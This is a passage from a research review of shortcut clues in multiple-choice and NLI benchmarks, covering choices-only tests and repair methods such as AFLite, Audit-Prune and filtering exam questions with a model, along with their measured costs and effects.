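A shortcut inflates a model's score only if the model still uses it when it can see the question. To test this, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions in which each question's right answer could serve as a wrong option for the other. They gave both questions in a pair the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different one right each time. A model that ignores the question can't score above 50% on such pairs.

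They found 820 questions and compared how 12 models ranked on them and on the original benchmarks. Only four of the 66 pairs of models changed order with five solved examples in the prompt (Kendall's τ = 0.88), and only three with ten (τ = 0.91). No model had ranked high mainly because of the options. But the ranking would also have stayed the same if all 12 models had gained a similar amount from the clues, so the test can't show that the scores were right.

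If shortcuts raised scores, models should do better on questions that have them. In BenchMarker's audit of 12 benchmarks, ten models instead averaged 73% on those questions and 77% on the rest, though questions with shortcuts may also be harder for other reasons. Removing the questions with shortcuts changed GPT-5's overall score from 87.8% to 87.7% and left the order of the ten models unchanged, while removing questions with several writing errors moved some models by two places. The models' scores were far apart to begin with, however, so a small bias would rarely have changed their order.

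SuperGPQA was the only benchmark on which models did better on the questions with shortcuts (53%, compared with 47% on those without). In the 2025 study of reasoning models, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well on SuperGPQA without the question as with it when they answered without reasoning first, so much of their ordinary score could have come from the answer options. Reasoning first clearly widened the gap between their scores with and without the question.

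For most of these benchmarks, there is good evidence that the options contain clues but little evidence that the clues add much to a prompted model's score. The changes in ranking that Chandak and colleagues found don't contradict this, because removing the options also removed every legitimate use of them. Balepur and Rudinger kept the format and made only the clues useless.

### Tests on models from 2026

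More capable models can find more clues in the answer options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 8,128 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. These were the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had not reliably answered from the options alone, so they should have been relatively free of clues.

A model that likes certain positions can beat chance without reading anything. Ovcharov therefore calculated the score that each model's habit would earn:

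expected score = q_A g_A + q_B g_B + q_C g_C + q_D g_D

Each q is how often the model picks a given letter, and each g is how often that letter is right. Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time, and A was right 29% of the time, so picking letters at the model's usual rates, regardless of the question, would score 28.7% on average.

| Model | Options only | Expected from habit | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
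| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |

The exam has been public since 2024, so the models might have memorised it. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each question and asked models to reproduce it, a task that knowledge of the law wouldn't help with. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the hidden option in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. But neither model was better at answering those questions from the options alone than at answering the others, so memory probably doesn't explain the excess. Ovcharov didn't report this test for GPT-5.6.

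Knowledge of the law is a more likely explanation. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "minor everyday transactions", the wording of the civil code, and one distractor is "various everyday transactions". A model that has learned the code can reject the distractor even when the question is missing. In LEXam, a set of law exams, the options only refer to statements in the question ("i and iii"), and models scored at chance when the question was missing. Options that make a complete claim can therefore reveal the right answer even if their writers had no habits that gave it away.

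*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models, several from 2026, on three sets of medical exam questions. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with answer options to 50.9% without them. Part of this fall is probably due to questions that are too vague without their options, since the study kept all of the questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found smaller falls, of 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for the older GPT-4o mini, which also shows that the size of the fall depends on the model and the questions.

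Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked each model to write the missing question from the options. The best model succeeded 26.8% of the time, though this test doesn't show whether it did so through memory or inference. The models answered between 56% and 71% of all questions correctly in the ordinary test but couldn't reconstruct them, so remembering or inferring the question can't account for most of the score. Shallow cues still could, because a model can use them without knowing the question, and the study didn't ask the models to answer from the options alone.

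Several of the findings above don't seem to have been repeated on models from 2026. These include the analysis of written reasoning, the changes in ranking under answer matching, and the results from Balepur and Rudinger's paired questions, which they tried only on models available by mid-2024. BenchMarker's audit appeared in 2026, but its ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Song and Park's *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) examined MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA using only models from 2024. Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuning results are less likely to go out of date, because the clues will stay in the benchmarks until someone changes the options.

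## Which repairs remove bias, and which only move it?

Benchmark makers can try to prevent clues while people write the items, or remove them later by deleting, editing or adding items. A classifier that exploited the old clues may fail on the repaired data because the clues are gone, or because different clues it hasn't learned have replaced them, so it is easy to overestimate how well a repair has worked. To find out which happened, researchers have to train a new classifier on the repaired data, preferably one unrelated to any model that helped with the repair. If the data are for training, it also matters whether models trained on them do better on data from elsewhere.

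### Giving writers a different task

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tested four changes to MultiNLI's data-collection method. Nineteen professional annotators, starting from Wikipedia text, wrote 8,500 training examples under the old method and 8,500 under each new one. The team then trained RoBERTa on each set and measured how much this helped it learn the eight language-understanding tasks in SuperGLUE. Without any NLI training, RoBERTa averaged 67.3 on those tasks.

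| What the writers did | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote one hypothesis per label for a sentence (the old method) | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Did the same for a whole paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Edited copies of the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Edited copies of a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| Wrote hypotheses to fit one sentence but not a similar one | 56.9% | 69.2 |

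Guessing would give about 33%, or 50% in the last row, which had only two labels. All four changes weakened the clues, but they also made the data less useful for training. The old method also did best when the team replaced RoBERTa with another model, XLNet. The team ran the methods one after another, and many annotators worked on more than one, so they had received more feedback by the time they reached the later methods. This should have put the old method at a slight disadvantage.

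Editing a copy of the premise reduced clues the most. A writer who starts from a complete sentence can make it false by changing one word, and the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared in the examples written this way. Some habits survived when annotators edited a similar sentence instead, and 24 of the 28 uses of "refused" in that set were in contradictions. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on that set scored 45.1% on it but 50.7% on MultiNLI, so the writers must still have shared some habits with MultiNLI's crowdworkers, though they showed them less often.

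Bowman and colleagues had hoped that editing would also save time, but every method took three to four minutes per prompt. They suggest that open-ended writing produces creativity that helps training, and that the artefacts are a tolerable side effect. That is a reason to keep open-ended writing for training data. Test sets aren't used for training, so the new methods could still be better for them.

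### Training the writers

Another approach is to keep the task but help crowdworkers do it better. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage, and collected about 1,500 questions with each.

In two of the groups, workers took a tutorial and then did three practice rounds. After each round they received feedback, and only the best 80% continued. Researchers graded the work in one of these groups, while fellow workers took over most of the grading in the other. A third group had to explain what made each question hard, and a fourth just wrote questions.

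| Group | Cost per question | RoBERTa's accuracy without the question | Gap between people and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrote questions | $1.75 | 69.9% | 7.0 points |
| Explained each question | $2.00 | 57.9% | 5.5 points |
| Feedback mostly from other workers | $5.00 | 57.7% | 9.7 points |
| Feedback from researchers | $3.76 | 52.0% | 13.9 points |

The last column covers only questions whose answer all the annotators agreed on, so ambiguous questions can't explain the gap. Feedback from researchers nearly doubled the gap. Feedback from other workers had less effect, probably because they graded inconsistently. Their agreement was 0.33, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the researchers. The explanations were mostly wasted effort. In a sample of 100, about 48 repeated another explanation almost word for word, and nearly all of those were trivial, such as "Good and deep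 knowledge is needed to answer this question".

Training didn't remove every clue. Given only the answer options, RoBERTa scored between 34% and 36% in all four groups, compared with 25% for guessing. Right answers tended to be longer than wrong ones, and a rule based on length alone did about as well as RoBERTa. The graders scored questions for clarity, difficulty, creativity and distracting wrong answers, but not for length, so writers had no reason to change it.

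The experiment also can't separate the effect of teaching workers from the effect of selecting them, because only 20% of those who finished the tutorial reached the final round, and they may have been better writers from the start.

Most of the extra cost is for training the writers, which happens once. Including the researchers' time, the questions cost $4.23 each, or roughly $3,900 more in total than 1,580 ordinary questions. If the same writers went on to produce 10,000 questions, their training would add only about 39 cents to each. It is unclear whether the resulting questions are better for training models. Nangia and colleagues found no real advantage for any of the four sets, though all of them were small.

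### Writing items to fool a model

Researchers can also pay people to find a model's weaknesses. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, did this in three rounds:

1. A crowdworker read a short passage and wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label.
2. A model labelled the pair. If it was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the others.
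3. If the model was wrong, other workers checked the label. Only confirmed errors went into the test set.
4. The researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and started the next round.

The first model was BERT, and the later ones were groups of RoBERTa models. Workers needed 3.4 tries per passage on average in the first round and 6.4 in the third. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing would give 33%.

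| Input and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on the new data as well | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Full input, trained on the new data as well | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

In the new data, the clues from SNLI and MultiNLI no longer worked, but a classifier trained on that data found others, so the repair had moved the bias. One possible reason is that workers can easily fool a model that associates "no" with contradiction by writing an entailed sentence containing "no". If enough workers do this, "no" becomes a clue to the other labels.

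In rounds 2 and 3 the full model barely beat the hypothesis-only one. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how difficult the tests are. But these tests consist of items that RoBERTa models had got wrong, so they are also unfair to RoBERTa. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa beat BERT by about five points and XLNet by more than a point. In rounds 2 and 3 its lead over BERT shrank to less than a point, and XLNet overtook it.

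Nie and colleagues also kept some annotators' work out of the training data, as Geva and colleagues recommend. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test and 49.7% on the items these annotators wrote. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible and conclude that their models don't rely too much on writing style. I think their results suggest the opposite. Before training on the new data, RoBERTa scored about the same on both (31.1% and 31.4%), so these annotators' items weren't harder. The gap appeared only after the model had trained on the other annotators' work, and BERT and XLNet showed the same gap of three to five points. It is still much smaller than the losses of 12 to 23 points on OpenBookQA.

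### Does trying to fool a model help?

Adversarial NLI had no control group. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a seven-month experiment that had one and cost about $50,000. The researchers randomly assigned workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either in the ordinary way or while trying to fool a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and those trying to fool the model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong.

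The researchers then trained RoBERTa on about 11,300 questions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the official one, and the last column averages the results for 12 existing datasets.

| Training questions | Test written to fool RoBERTa | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 38.0 |
| Any questions by people trying to fool BERT | 21.3 | 42.6 |
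| Ordinary questions | 12.8 | 43.9 |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on adversarial tests but reduced it on others. On nine of the 12 datasets, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones, and on six of those the gap was more than ten points.

Most of RoBERTa's loss came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. When the training set also included failed attempts, RoBERTa did almost as well on the adversarial test and lost only about a point elsewhere. Keeping only the successful questions distorts the sample. For example, BERT was apparently good with dates, so questions starting with "when" rarely fooled it. They made up 148 of 1,130 held-out ordinary questions but only 50 of 1,130 questions that fooled BERT. Questions that fooled BERT may also contain more mistakes, since a correct answer is marked wrong when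 the official answer is wrong.

The one exception was DROP, which requires arithmetic. RoBERTa scored 34.1 on it after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 24.4 after training on ordinary ones. Workers trying to fool BERT had written more questions about numbers, and DROP's questions also came from people trying to beat a model. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit, which would limit how much they can focus on a model's weaknesses.

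### Deleting what a classifier can predict

Deleting items with clues, the obvious way to repair an existing dataset, can easily create a new clue. In a sample of 8,500 MultiNLI examples that Bowman and colleagues analysed, "no" occurs 461 times, 407 of them in contradictions. A simple classifier would learn to label hypotheses containing "no" as contradictions and get those 407 right. If we delete everything it gets right, the 54 remaining uses will all be in entailed or neutral hypotheses, so "no" will perfectly indicate that the label is not contradiction.

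To make "no" uninformative, we would have to keep only 27 of the contradictions that contain it, so that they make up a third of the remaining 81 uses. That means deleting 380 examples, or 4.5% of the sample, because of one word. Deleting them also lowers the share of contradictions in the sample from about 33% to 30%, which slightly changes the statistics of every other word. This practical problem adds to the theoretical limits of balancing that Schwartz and Stanovsky describe.

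AFLite, an algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, deals with this by checking again after each round of deletions. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI:

1. They trained RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data and used it to convert each of the other examples into a list of numbers.
2. They split these examples at random many times. Each time, they trained a simple linear classifier on one part and had it label the other.
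3. They gave each example a predictability score, the share of these attempts that got its label right.
4. They deleted the examples with the highest scores, as long as the scores were above a threshold.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 until too few examples were above the threshold or the dataset had shrunk to a minimum size.

If a round of deletions makes "no" a clue to the opposite label, the new classifiers can learn that clue, and the next round can delete some of the exceptions to the original pattern too. Unlike the filter behind SWAG, AFLite doesn't need a supply of replacement answers or a newly trained language model for each round.

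AFLite cut SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92% to about 62% on the remaining examples. The numbers in step 1 represent the premise as well as the hypothesis, so AFLite also deletes examples that are easy for good reasons, and the drop doesn't show that 30 points of the original score came from artefacts.

Better evidence comes from HANS, the test set aimed at models that rely on word overlap. It covers three forms of that shortcut. The table gives an example sentence pair for each, along with RoBERTa's accuracy after training on different versions of SNLI.

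| Shortcut: assume entailment if… | Pair that breaks it | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The premise contains every word of the hypothesis | The judge was thanked by the lawyer / The judge thanked the lawyer | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise | The nurse behind the pilot slept / The pilot slept | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
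| The hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise | If the guests left, the band stopped / The guests left | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

Models trained on the filtered data did better than those trained on three times as much unfiltered data, and much better than those trained on a random sample of the same size. However, these scores cover only the pairs where the right answer is "not entailed". A model that always gave that answer would score 100%, so some of the improvement may come from answering "entailment" less often. Results on other tests were mixed. For example, filtering helped slightly with logic but lowered accuracy on sentence structure from 72.6% to 69.9%.

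HANS is easy to extend because its makers generated the sentences from templates, and it shows exactly which shortcut a model has taken. But it can detect only the shortcuts it was designed to test, so a model could pass all three parts and still treat the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction.

### Changing one word

Counterfactual editing avoids throwing data away. Annotators make the smallest change to an existing example that changes its label. For example, one premise in Bowman and colleagues' data mentions a standpoint believed to "promote Deaf people's right to collective space". A hypothesis that repeats this statement is entailed. An annotator changed "promote" to "demote" in the hypothesis, which made it a contradiction.

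If a dataset contains both versions, each shared word occurs once with each label, so words like "standpoint" and "right" can't become clues, but the changed word still can. If editors usually make statements false by adding a negative verb, "demote" and similar verbs will predict contradiction just as "no" did. To prevent this, editors also have to change the premise, so that the statement with "demote" is true in one pair and false in another. Schuster and colleagues did this with their four pairs about Tim Roth.

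A contrast set uses the same idea for testing. Experts take an item from an existing test and write close variants, most of which have a different answer. A model that overlooks the change will give both versions the same answer and get one of them wrong, even if it does well on the original test.

Kaushik and colleagues report that in earlier work by some of the same researchers, models trained on counterfactually edited data generalised better to other datasets. Few other repairs have evidence of better transfer. But editing takes more labour than deletion, because someone has to check the label of every edited item, while the items left after deletion have already been checked.

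### Repairing TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has been repaired several times, and each repair left or exposed another clue to the correct answer. Namjoo and colleagues recount that in the original multiple-choice version, several of the wrong answers to a question could be paraphrases of one another. In 2025 Turner and Kurzeja showed that a small classifier could come close to the best published scores without seeing the question, by picking the odd one out and rejecting options that meant the same thing.

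The revised benchmark gave each question only two options, the best true answer and the best false one, so there was no odd one out. But the true answers still contained "no" more often than the false ones. The six-feature classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, and Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned model picked the right option 83% of the time without being given the question.

Namjoo and colleagues then devised a method called Audit-Prune, which deletes the pairs that contribute most to the pattern. For each pair and each feature f, such as the number of negations, they calculate

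d_f = (value in the true answer − value in the false answer) / standard deviation of the feature

They do the same for the average true and false answers, which shows the usual direction of the difference. The score of a pair is

b = Σ |β_f| × |d_f|

where β_f is the weight that the classifier gives the feature, and the sum includes only features for which the pair differs in the usual direction. Suppose that negation has a weight of 0.8 and that the true answer in a pair has more negations than the false one, by two standard deviations. If true answers usually have more negations, this adds 1.6 to the score. If the false answer had more, it would add nothing, because such a pair works against the clue.

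The algorithm deletes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. It then restores any pairs it can without exceeding this limit. On TruthfulQA, this reduced 790 pairs to 476 and the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. Retraining was essential, because when Namjoo and colleagues scored all the pairs once and deleted them in order of score, the AUC never fell below 0.583. AFLite left an AUC of 0.603 when it kept the same number of pairs, which is unsurprising since it doesn't target those six features.

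An AUC of 0.528 is not independent evidence of success, because the algorithm runs until it reaches that target. It also doesn't measure clues outside the six features, and the model that scored 83% may have used many of those.

As a more independent test, Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers to recognise true statements, using either the full benchmark or the pruned one, and tested them on 131 new pairs of answers. A language model had written these pairs so that the surface clues pointed to the false answer. The classifiers' average accuracy was 49% after training on the full benchmark and 59% after training on the pruned one. On 131 pairs with natural wording, the averages were 63% and 61% respectively. So pruning improved accuracy when the surface clues were misleading, but not when the wording was natural.

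Some of this was arguably not bias, since a negative answer to a question about a myth is often right. Deleting pairs with such answers makes "no" less useful as a clue, but it also makes the benchmark a less faithful sample of common myths. Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation can be appropriate here, but argue that in a general test of truthfulness it shouldn't reveal so much about which answer is correct. That is reasonable, though someone who wants to know how a model handles myths may prefer the original 790 pairs.

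### A filter built with one model

A language model can also do the filtering, by deleting the questions it can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov used this method to produce the 8,128 exam questions for Ukrainian judges, and GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% on them when shown only the options.

Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options for each of the full set's 11,990 questions eight times, in random orders, and deleted a question if Haiku chose correctly at least five times. Random guessing would meet that threshold only 2.7% of the time. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Its accuracy was 38.3% before filtering and 20.4% on the questions that remained.

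The filter found real clues. Eleven of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% on a sample of the deleted items without seeing the questions. But the filter could find only clues that Haiku was able to use. GoldenSwag has a similar weakness. It looked cleaner than HellaSwag until a model was trained on its options.

Haiku's 20.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing because the filter tends to keep questions on which Haiku picks a wrong option. This biases the filtered exam against Haiku and any model that tends to pick the same wrong options. With the question included, Haiku scored 80.5% on a sample of the deleted items and 57.5% on a sample of the remaining ones, while GPT-5.6 scored 96% on both. Comparing the two models on the filtered exam would therefore exaggerate GPT-5.6's lead.

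Ovcharov also tried rewriting instead of deleting, replacing the wrong options with right answers to other questions. Those answers state real law, so they shouldn't sound implausible. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8% on 197 rewritten items, because the repair had overcorrected and made the right answer look wrong.

Ovcharov calls the new version just as exploitable as the old one, because someone could reverse the clue. That seems too pessimistic. If we rule out Sonnet's choice and guess among the other three options, we are right

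(1 − 0.168) / 3 = 27.7%

of the time, which is hardly better than 25% and far below 38.6%. A model that could rank all four options might gain more. But the reversed clue still does harm, since it may pull a model towards wrong answers and understate what it knows.

### What each repair costs and what it buys

| Repair | Cost | Effect on clues | Transfer to other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing copies of the premise | No extra writing time | Large reduction | Worse than ordinary writing |
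| Training writers | About $3,900 for the 1,580 questions | Fewer clues in passage and options, same clues in options alone | No clear change |
| Writing to fool a model | Bonuses, repeated attempts and checking | Old clues gone, new ones appear | Better on adversarial tests, usually worse elsewhere |
| AFLite | Two-thirds of SNLI | Removes what a linear classifier can predict, valid or not | Better on HANS, mixed elsewhere |
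| Counterfactual edits | Writing and checking a new item each time | Balances the unchanged words | Better in early work |
| Audit-Prune | 40% of TruthfulQA's pairs | Nearly removes six chosen features | Better only when clues point the wrong way |
| Filtering with one model | 32% of the exam questions | Removes what that model can use | Not tested |

The last column matters mainly for training data. For a test, it matters more whether the clues are gone and whether the remaining items still represent the task. By that standard, editing premises and training writers look better than their transfer results suggest, while writing to fool a model looks worse because it ties the test to one model's weaknesses. The methods for changing how a model trains, which Zhang and colleagues compared, don't repair the test.

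AI agents can now do some of the checking. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The agent looked for unclear instructions, broken software environments and faulty grading, so a question can pass even if its right answer stands out from the wrong ones.

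For multiple-choice tests, Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will remain. This should catch more clues, though a later model may find others. Changing the format is a more lasting repair where the subject allows it. Answer matching removes the options altogether. The law exams in LEXam keep them but make them meaningless without the question, so even a stronger model can't find clues in the options alone.
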